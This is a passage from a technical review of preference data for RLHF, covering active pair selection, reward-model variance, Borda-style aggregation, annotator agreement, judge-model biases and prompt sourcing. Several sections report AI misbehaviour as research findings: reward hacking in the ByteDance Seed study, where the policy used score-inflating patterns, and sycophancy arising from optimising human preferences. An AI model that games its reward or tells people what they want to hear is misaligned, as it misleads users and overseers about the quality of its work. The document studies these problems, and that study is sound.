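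The second test used Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, with Pythia-2.8B as the policy. The method selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs, and the baseline took the same number from the start of the file. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred responses on 500 prompts at each of three sampling temperatures. Models trained on the selected pairs did better than the baseline models at every temperature and for both dataset sizes.

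This is weaker evidence than it appears that the method saves labels. The dataset has only one pair per prompt, so the method chose among prompts, not among responses to a prompt. People had already labelled all the pairs, and the SFT model had been trained on every preferred response, including those outside the labelling budget. The baseline used the first half of the file rather than a random sample, so if the file isn't shuffled, the baseline may contain a different mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from the whole dataset. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

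### Changing how responses are sampled

After a first round of preference training has moved the policy away from the reference, *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how responses are sampled. The reason is that DPO's loss depends on errors in the predicted probability that one response wins, whereas the true objective depends on errors in the reward gap. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so a small error about a pair with a gap of 3 moves the probability about 5.5 times less than the same error about a tied pair. Ordinary sampling therefore gives too little weight to pairs with large gaps.

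PILAF compensates by drawing more of them. Half the pairs come from the current policy as usual. In the other half, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. If $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores that the policy and the reference give to the possible next tokens, the two versions use

$$(1+\beta)\,h_\theta - \beta\, h_{\text{ref}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-\beta)\,h_\theta + \beta\, h_{\text{ref}}$$

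Feng and colleagues prove that, with an exact version of this scheme, a step that lowers the DPO loss moves in the direction that raises the true objective fastest, apart from a second-order error. The practical version approximates the scheme token by token.

They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with $\beta = 0.1$, against ordinary sampling and two other schemes. One draws eight responses and submits the two with the highest and lowest implicit reward for labeling, and the other takes one response from the policy and one from the reference. Labels arrive once per pass through the prompts in the iterative setting and at every step in the online setting. Higher (less negative) values of the reward and the objective are better.

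| Sampling | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Policy and reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other schemes' final reward with about 40% less training, and so with fewer labels. In the online setting, it gained little reward over ordinary sampling but had a much lower KL divergence. Generating each pair takes about 1.5 times as much compute, which is worthwhile if people do the labelling. In these experiments, however, a reward model supplied the labels according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the simulated labellers satisfied the theorem's assumption exactly,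 and the same reward model scored the results. In the first round, when the policy and the reference are identical, PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling. Han and colleagues address that round, so the two methods are complementary.

There is less agreement on whether to label near-ties or pairs with a clear winner. In Feng and colleagues' general formula, the information in a label is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.018 for a reward gap of 4. Near-ties are therefore the most informative, provided that the responses differ in ways the model can detect. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection method on the same idea. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and reports results that match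 or beat those of fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels.

These methods may be solving different problems. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, labeling near-ties helps estimate the reward precisely. But a single label on a near-tie is close to a coin flip, and DPO trains on it as if it were certain. Choosing pairs with a clear winner also avoids the near-duplicates that lowered refusal rates in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Han and colleagues' criterion doesn't settle which pairs to label, because their proof absorbs $p(1-p)$ into the constants.

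Selection may also gain little when the pool is already good. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares an active selection rule with random choice at equal budgets in online DPO, and raises the possibility that fresh samples from a strong model are so rich that the rule can add little.

### Accurate rankings and a flat objective

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning. The reward model must also give clearly different scores to the responses the policy generates. They measure this by the reward variance for a prompt, the average squared distance of a response's score from the mean score under the current policy.

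Suppose a policy gives two responses a probability of 50% each. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. The mean score is 0.5 in each case, but the variance is 0.25 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. Raising the better response's probability by one percentage point adds 0.01 to the average reward under the first model and 0.0002 under the second, so the second model's objective is 50 times flatter. With a KL penalty, the difference remains even at the optimum. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy chooses the better response almost always under the first model, but only 55% of the time under the second.

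In this example, a developer could remove the difference by multiplying the second model's scores by 50. This is why Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The problem is more serious when a reward model separates fluent answers from gibberish by a wide margin but gives all fluent answers nearly the same score. Its scores vary widely overall, but a policy that writes only fluent answers gets almost no signal. Multiplying the scores would amplify their errors along with the small differences between fluent answers.

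Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount, whether measured by the true reward or the reward model's score. This minimum scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer. A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong can be fast if it scores one very good response far above the rest. A third shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. The last two theorems assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, and all three assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

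To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that needs no value network. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback's responses. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. These are the figures for some of the models:

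| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

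Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even beat training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures come from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. The other five, which were trained, rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so comparing them cannot show which property helped. Training the reward model on responses from the policy it will score raised both, so the results do support that practice.

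GRPO compensates for small reward gaps by dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this also amplifies noise in the scores. After the division, scores of 1 and 0 have the same effect as 0.51 and 0.49. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that dividing this way speeds up convergence under mild assumptions. But suppose each score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A gap of 0.02 between two responses then has the wrong sign about 39% of the time, and GRPO's update is as large as it would be if the sign were right. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum level of noise in GRPO's gradient estimate that grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that, with a Bradley–Terry reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and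 the diversity of responses.

Only methods that increase the reward gradually need reward variance. Best-of-n sampling uses just the reward model's ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### One score for people who disagree

Accuracy and variance both assume there is a true reward to compare with. The reward model has to output one number for each response even when labellers want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they had. They proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning against the alternatives.

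*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score although a majority prefers blue. This scoring rule also rewards dishonesty. If blue's three supporters claimed to like red least, red would fall to 4 wins and blue would come first with 6.

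Borda count also does not account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, while the few who need it would benefit greatly from hearing about it. If 80% of labels favour leaving it out, the fitted score gap is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the trained policy leaves the grant out about a million times as often as it mentions it.

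Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if each person reliably picks the response they prefer, no algorithm can always recover average benefit from such comparisons. Inconsistent choices help because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this to bound the welfare lost by choosing the Borda winner, though the bound loosens as choices become more consistent.

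As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. They tested it on the Anthropic dialogues, where some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how often reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model did so 52.4% of the time when trained on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% on both. With both sets of labels, scoring each response by the low end of its distribution cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The distribution alone didn't help, as scoring by its average gave a rate of 32.1%. The team did not train a policy on these scores, so the effect on a finished chatbot is untested.

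The voting theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs of responses are compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real comparisons are sparse and that one network has to generalise across prompts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds, citing earlier work, that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast number of possible outputs and changes as data is collected. Borda count therefore only approximates what a real reward model learns.

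Unequal comparisons matter most for anyone choosing pairs to label. If the five people compare only red with blue, blue scores higher because it wins 3–2. If they compare each of those colours only with green, red scores higher because it wins 5–0 and blue wins 3–2. The choice of pairs can therefore decide whose preference wins when people disagree, whereas it affects only how quickly the model learns the true reward when everyone shares one. Both Han and colleagues' criterion and PILAF assume a single shared reward.

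## Measurements of people and models as judges

Choosing which pairs to label helps only if the labels carry information about what people want. The simplest check is to have a second person judge the same pair.

### How often people agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening looked for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text, but it doesn't seem to have produced labellers who agreed with each other more.

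Agreement was lower at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at every turn, using their own idea of what was helpful. Anthropic selected the workers for how well they wrote, not for the quality of their labels, and roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. The researchers suspected that these comparisons were harder than average, since their reward model also did worse on them.

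Papers on newer datasets often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For graded scales, a weighted version treats "A is much better" against "B is much better" as a far larger disagreement than two opposite slight preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs, each with three to five labels from a pool of over 6,400 people.

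That number describes the dataset after cleaning. For each pair, the team kept the three labels closest to each other, on a scale from −3 to 3, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. From labels of −3, 2, 2 and 3, this filter would drop the dissenting −3. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports kappa at each step of the same procedure on an earlier dataset: 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after this filter, and 0.878 after also removing pairs whose average rounded to zero.

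Without filtering, agreement between annotators is modest. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, which has four labels on each of 10,000 pairs, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where annotators had rated each response separately. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even though the team didn't count pairs where everyone had chosen a tie or only a slight preference.

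Experts also disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. OpenAI's contractors had agreed about as often four years earlier, on shorter and more varied tasks. Kappa ranged from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts.

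### The accuracy ceiling

The 2026 paper calls its 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model that learns from these labels. Lambert similarly wrote in Interconnects in 2023 that reward models agree with labellers only 60–70% of the time because the raw data probably allow no more.

Both claims treat the agreement between two people as a limit on how well a model can predict one of them. But a second labeller has bad days and odd tastes, and an ideal predictor has neither. For a given pair, let $q$ be the share of labellers who would choose the more popular response. A predictor that always names the popular response is right with probability $q$. Two labellers drawn at random agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is lower unless everyone agrees or opinion is evenly split. Averaged over all pairs, with agreement $A$ and the best achievable accuracy $C$,

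$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Suppose two labellers agree on 73% of pairs. If 46% of the pairs have an obvious winner and the other 54% are coin flips, the labellers agree on all of the first group and half of the second, and the ideal predictor also scores 73%. If instead every pair is equally hard, with 84% of labellers on one side, two labellers still agree 73% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2$), but the ideal predictor scores 84%. Real datasets fall somewhere between these two cases.

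| Labellers | Agreement | Ceiling if pairs are clear wins or coin flips | Ceiling if pairs are equally hard | Accuracy of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| InstructGPT, second group | 77.3% | 77.3% | 86.9% | – |
| Experts on research reports | 71.4% | 71.4% | 82.7% | 65.7% |

OpenAI's reward model may therefore have been at its ceiling or about 11 points below it. The 2026 paper attributes most of its model's remaining error to ambiguous pairs, which would be right only in the first case.

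Three labels per pair aren't enough to tell whether a dataset mixes clear wins with coin flips or contains equally hard pairs, because the rate of pairwise agreement determines the share of unanimous verdicts. A fourth label would help, since at the same rate of agreement the mixture produces more 4–0 and 2–2 results and fewer 3–1 results.

There is some direct evidence that models can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, the reward model matched the crowdworkers' labels more often than Anthropic's researchers did. The largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained only on the crowdworkers' labels. Training on many noisy labels evidently averaged out some of the noise.

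The ceiling also depends on how the correct label is chosen. If it is the majority vote of three experts, the upper figure for the research reports rises from 83% to 92%. A predictor that knows who is labelling could do better still, to the extent that people differ in consistent ways.

### Why people disagree

Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of the disputed pairs by hand and sorted the causes of disagreement into categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

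| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response used 356 words to list the factors to consider, and the other used 53 to say that it depends on the person. Another prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response described itself as a database server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. In neither case has the dissenting labeller made a mistake. (The categories involve judgement too. When three of the researchers classified the same disputes, their kappa was just under 0.6.)

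Most pipelines nevertheless treat the minority's labels as noise and train on the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way scored the two responses about as far apart on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Training on every individual label didn't fix this, but a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. Ordinary reward models combine people's votes roughly by Borda count, and their scores give little indication of which votes were close.

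The choice of judges matters more on contested subjects. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the responses. Participants chose their own topics, but the instructions steered most conversations towards personal values or controversial issues. Even participants who asked the same question differed from one another. In one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists, seven authors were religious and seven were not.

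The models' ranking depended on the sample. With random groups of 100 people, the ten best models were nearly tied. Relative to the overall ranking, palm-2 fell four places among US participants, llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. When a group of 100 white Americans picked the model, the average rating across the US population was at least as high as when a representative group of 100 picked it, but non-white participants were worse off.

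In PRISM's US sample, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time. Participants usually saw four responses, so 45% is well above the 25% expected by chance. PRISM was designed to find disagreement, so its results are weak evidence of how much people disagree about, for example, requests to fix a spreadsheet formula.

Some people also answer the same question differently at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people can answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labelling tasks involving values invite the same behaviour,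 but accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality mostly do not.

Researchers using PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, removed the annotators whose ratings were least consistent. This changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Removing people at random would also flip some close votes, so the 18.6% figure alone proves little. Their finding that the inconsistency leans in a particular direction is more troubling, because collecting more labels of the same kind won't cancel it out. Inconsistency also limits personalised reward models, which need each person's preferences to be stable enough to learn.

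Labellers also disagree because they read the instructions differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person and comforting to another, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Better instructions can reduce this disagreement. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a project to label answers as harmful or harmless, researchers and annotators at first disagreed about, for example, whether a wrong answer counts as harmful. After the team replaced its simple criteria and checked batches of work for two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The first *HelpSteer2* (2024) collection combined extra review with heavy filtering, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, but about half of all annotations were discarded.

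High agreement of this kind shows that labellers have learned the developer's definition. That may be what the developer wants for judgments of harm, but for the length of an answer about necklaces, it replaces people's differing tastes with a house style.

### What sways human judges

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and had crowdworkers mark the errors. They annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves as a reference. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more when the tone was assertive and fewer when it was cautious.

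Separate groups of crowdworkers rated assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show which causes which, since better answers may sound more confident. The comparison of error rates is stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the tone, although they acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased.

Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered overall scores the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. They also replaced some responses with ones a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly called these irrelevant but also rated them as less factual, which suggests that a bad first impression lowers other ratings too.

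Reward models can pick up the same weakness. Bai and colleagues describe three test pairs, each contrasting an admission of ignorance with a thorough-sounding answer that contained misleading information. Their reward model confidently scored the misleading answer higher in all three. Anthropic had told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. People wrote the three test pairs, though, and the reward model had been trained only on text from models, so unfamiliar text may explain part of its failure.

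The evidence on length is mixed. In PRISM, where the system prompts asked for at most 50 words, extra characters still raised a response's score. But length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied. People may therefore prefer longer answers on average even if a large minority dislike them.

Labellers may also reward responses that agree with them. Hosking and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that optimising for human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. This risk depends partly on how the task is designed. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts and judged the responses, so someone who had just stated an opinion could choose the response that endorsed it. OpenAI's labellers mostly judged responses to customers' prompts, which removes that temptation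 but means they have to guess what the customer meant. Lambert still lists this as an open question. Using a separate judge makes live conversation impractical, because the next turn has to wait for the judgement.

### Language models as judges

AI feedback keeps the pipeline but replaces the human labeller with a language model, partly because a model is cheaper. A typical comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference has about 6,000 characters of conversation and responses, or roughly 1,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute needs four minutes just to read it, which would cost 60 pence at the £9 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid. For a judge model, the same text is about 1,500 tokens, which cost less than half a cent to process at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens. Having the model write out its reasoning would raise this to perhaps a few cents.

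A judge model's speed may matter as much, because it can label the current policy's responses the same day. Lambert describes a small contract for human preference data that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data likely to be thrown away. The policy may have changed by the last batch.

On at least one task, a model agreed with the consensus more than a typical person did. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 assessments per response. OpenAI's o3 model had an agreement of 0.583 with their mean score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.320 between individual crowdworkers and the mean of the others. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they inspected its disagreements with the crowdworkers,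 but they had written the criteria that o3 was applying, so this is weak evidence that o3 was right.

However, a group of judges can be more accurate than one good judge. If five people each have an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 84% of the time. Asking one model five times helps much less if it makes the same mistake each time. People share biases too, as the experiments on tone show, but when a single model labels a whole dataset, no other judge's labels can offset its biases.

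Some biases of judge models are easy to detect, such as position bias, the tendency to favor a response because it comes first or second. In HelpSteer2-Preference, people preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though this gap may have arisen because stronger models supplied more of the second responses. Wang and colleagues contrast the gap with position biases of 25% to 75% that earlier researchers measured in GPT-4 and Claude. A developer can have a model judge each pair in both orders and discard inconsistent verdicts, which doubles the number of judgments.

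Self-preference is harder to remove. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to favour its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. If GPT-4 both labels the training pairs and judges the test, this bias raises the score and doesn't show up as an error. They see this problem in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, where GPT-4 chose some of the "correct" responses.

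Zhang and colleagues found that judge models also consistently favour one response when people disagree about which is better. The judges therefore penalise a model for asking what an ambiguous prompt means, or for declining a request that some people consider unsafe. The resulting dataset looks clean, so the developer can't see from it that there was a choice to make.

As of late 2024, human labels still improved models as judges. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0% and GPT-4o scored 86.7% when prompted to act as judges. A reward model built from the same Llama model and trained on the human ratings and preferences in HelpSteer2 scored 94.1%. However, RewardBench has known flaws, and both prompted models are now old.

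### Combining people and models

A mixed scheme has the model label most pairs and uses people where they help most. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several versions against human gold labels. Among the model-based versions, a language model alone agreed least with the gold labels. Adding human curation helped, and agreement was highest when the model also received relevant examples retrieved for each new pair. That version also agreed with the gold labels more than fresh human annotation did. Part of the advantage may be that a model shown the gold standard's guidelines and examples can apply them the same way every time, while a new labeller brings new habits.

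An alternative is to send people the pairs on which the model is unsure. This works best when the uncertainty is about facts. For example, a lawyer can settle whether a legal answer cites the right rule. But when the question is whether a 53-word answer about necklaces is better than a 356-word one, asking another person only adds another preference. The table of causes suggests that many hard pairs are matters of taste like this. For those, a developer needs either a sample of the intended users or an explicit decision about style.

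By 2026, practice had shifted towards using models as judges, though how far is unclear. Lambert writes that the mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and that many teams new to RLHF skip human data. No one has released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that human specialists remain valuable because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring them despite having the strongest models. They knew of no evidence on how well models acting as specialists compare with real ones. The hiring is some evidence of the specialists' value, but it doesn't show that they were comparing responses. According to Lambert, human effort now also goes into writing prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do.

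## Experiments on choosing prompts

Every comparison starts from a prompt. Developers can hire people to write prompts, take them from logs of real conversations, reuse a public dataset, or generate them with a language model. WildChat, for example, is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. Magpie generates prompts by giving a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues by writing a user's message.

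### Swapping one source for another

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, contains a useful set of swaps. The team started with prompts it had already used for SFT, added other sources in various combinations, and trained a model with DPO on each mixture. It ran most of these tests on an 8-billion-parameter model and averaged the scores on about a dozen benchmarks. Four of the mixtures added a single source:

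| Added to the SFT prompts | Kind of source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, with its original responses | Public dataset | 61.35 |
| Existing instructions with extra constraints attached | Edited prompts | 60.87 |
| WildChat prompts left out of SFT | User logs | 60.86 |
| Persona prompts, written for imagined users | Model-written | 60.84 |

User logs and model-written prompts scored about the same, and the public dataset scored half a point higher. That lead is too small to act on. The team lists one larger mixture twice, with averages of 62.27 and 61.25, so either identical runs can differ by a point or the two runs differed in some way the table doesn't record. The sources also vary in size, since the final recipes use about 83,000 of the left-out WildChat prompts but only about 20,000 persona prompts. Most of the benchmarks have checkable answers, so the average would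 hardly show whether real users' prompts help a model with the untidy requests such users send.

Model-written persona prompts requiring precise instruction-following raised both the average score and the score on IFEval, a benchmark for that skill. Persona prompts for maths and coding didn't improve scores on their target benchmarks and slightly lowered the average.

None of these runs isolates the effect of using prompts from Magpie or from hired writers. Labellers hired by OpenAI wrote most of InstructGPT's fine-tuning prompts, but when OpenAI compared its data with public datasets, the answers differed as well as the prompts. A developer therefore can't tell from these experiments whether hired writers are worth their cost.

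The team also tested whether preference training needs prompts that the model hasn't seen in SFT. It compared 100,000 prompts from the SFT data with prompts from the same datasets that weren't used in SFT, and the new prompts did slightly better. The result for WildChat is unclear, because the mixture with only the reused WildChat prompts appears twice, with average scores of 62.27 and 61.25. Adding the new WildChat prompts gave 61.55, which falls between the two. All these differences are small, so a developer who is short of prompts loses little by using the same ones in both stages.

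### More prompts or more responses

A developer with a fixed number of labels can spread them over many prompts or collect several for each of a few prompts. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches for reward models, using a set of 11,000 maths questions. In one series, they used all the questions and varied the number of sampled solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions, starting with an eighth of the set. Both series therefore started at 55,000 examples, with five solutions to each of 11,000 questions in the first and 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions in the second.

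Among datasets of equal size, the one with more questions always produced the better reward model, measured by how often the model's top choice among 4 or 64 solutions was correct. The advantage was larger with 64 solutions. Accuracy also rose almost linearly as the team added questions. But maths solutions are right or wrong, so the result might not carry over unchanged to matters of taste.

*Tulu 3* reports similar evidence for DPO. Adding pairs with new prompts improved several benchmarks. The team then expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding prompts, by using nearly all six possible pairs of the four existing responses to each prompt. The average score barely changed, and some scores fell slightly. This is a weaker test than Hou and colleagues' because each prompt had only four responses, so the extra pairs mostly reused responses already in the data.

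Adding prompts helped the policy much less. Hou and colleagues trained policies with PPO on more than 200,000 prompts and tested them during training. The reward rose throughout, but scores on maths and coding benchmarks climbed quickly and then almost levelled off. The later checkpoints had also received more updates and moved further from the SFT model, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of prompts. Comparing small and large pools of prompts after the same number of updates would isolate it better.

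Sampling more responses per prompt also had diminishing returns, and most of the gain came from increasing the number from one to four. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average over five benchmarks was 50.7 before PPO, 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, four responses gave 53.5 and sixteen gave 53.6. On AlignBench, a test of general preferences, sixteen responses did markedly worse. The team recommends sampling four or eight responses per prompt, using a moderate number of good prompts for the policy, and using as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model.

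It may make sense to treat the two stages differently because reward-model training and DPO learn from labels, and a label on a new prompt adds information about a new situation. In reinforcement learning, an extra prompt has no label, and the reward model can score the responses only from the labels it was trained on. Hou and colleagues also suspect that reward-model errors limit policy training.

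### The ByteDance Seed study

A team at ByteDance Seed, the research division of TikTok's parent company, tested prompt quantity at a much larger scale. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. They had one million prompts from public sources and human annotators, and collected another five million, mostly from open sources, covering maths, coding, instruction-following and creative writing. (A figure caption says six million new prompts, which may be the total.)

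When trained on the whole pool of prompts, the small model averaged 37.7 on the team's test set, the same as with the original million prompts. It peaked at about 3,500 steps and then declined. Depending on the batch size, it may have peaked before it had seen the whole pool. At InstructGPT's 512 prompts per step, 3,500 steps would use only 1.8 million prompts.

To find out why, the team looked at the rewards. For most tasks, a reward model compared the policy's response with a reference and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant equally good. The reference was the known answer for reasoning tasks, and for other tasks it was the one that a Bradley–Terry reward model rated best among several SFT responses. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which was suspicious because such references should be hard to beat. When the team read the high-scoring responses, many were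 worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score. This is reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward. It was more common and more severe at higher scores.

The team's remedy, called Pre-PPO, keeps only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, roughly 500,000, and adds them to the original million. Scores run higher in some subjects than in others, so the team first normalised them within each subject. It also trained on coding prompts alone at first, then added maths, then everything else. Unit tests can check code, which makes the reward harder to exploit.

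| Model and test set | Original million | With both changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25B, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 |
| About 25B, harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 |
| About 150B, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 |
| About 150B, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 |

Human evaluators also gave the large model a higher overall score, up from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01), although only one of the five categories, science and maths, showed a statistically significant gain. The one regression the evaluators noticed was more frequent problems with how code was displayed.

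Most of the gain came from choosing prompts. On the harder test set, Pre-PPO alone raised the large model's score by 1.1 points, and the new order added 0.3. In the small model, Pre-PPO made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the baseline stalled while the model with selected prompts kept improving. Keeping the bottom 20% or 50% of prompts instead of 10% gave worse results.

These are modest gains for a large collection effort. The team picked each method's best checkpoint using the first test set, which inflates both methods' results, and the second set shares some prompts with the first. The tests vary how much of the low-scoring end to keep, but don't include a random 10% of the new prompts as a control, so part of the benefit could come from adding fewer prompts of any kind. Keeping 20% hurt results, which is some evidence against this explanation, since it's hard to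 see why another half-million prompts would hurt if their scores didn't matter.

### Hard prompts and hard pairs

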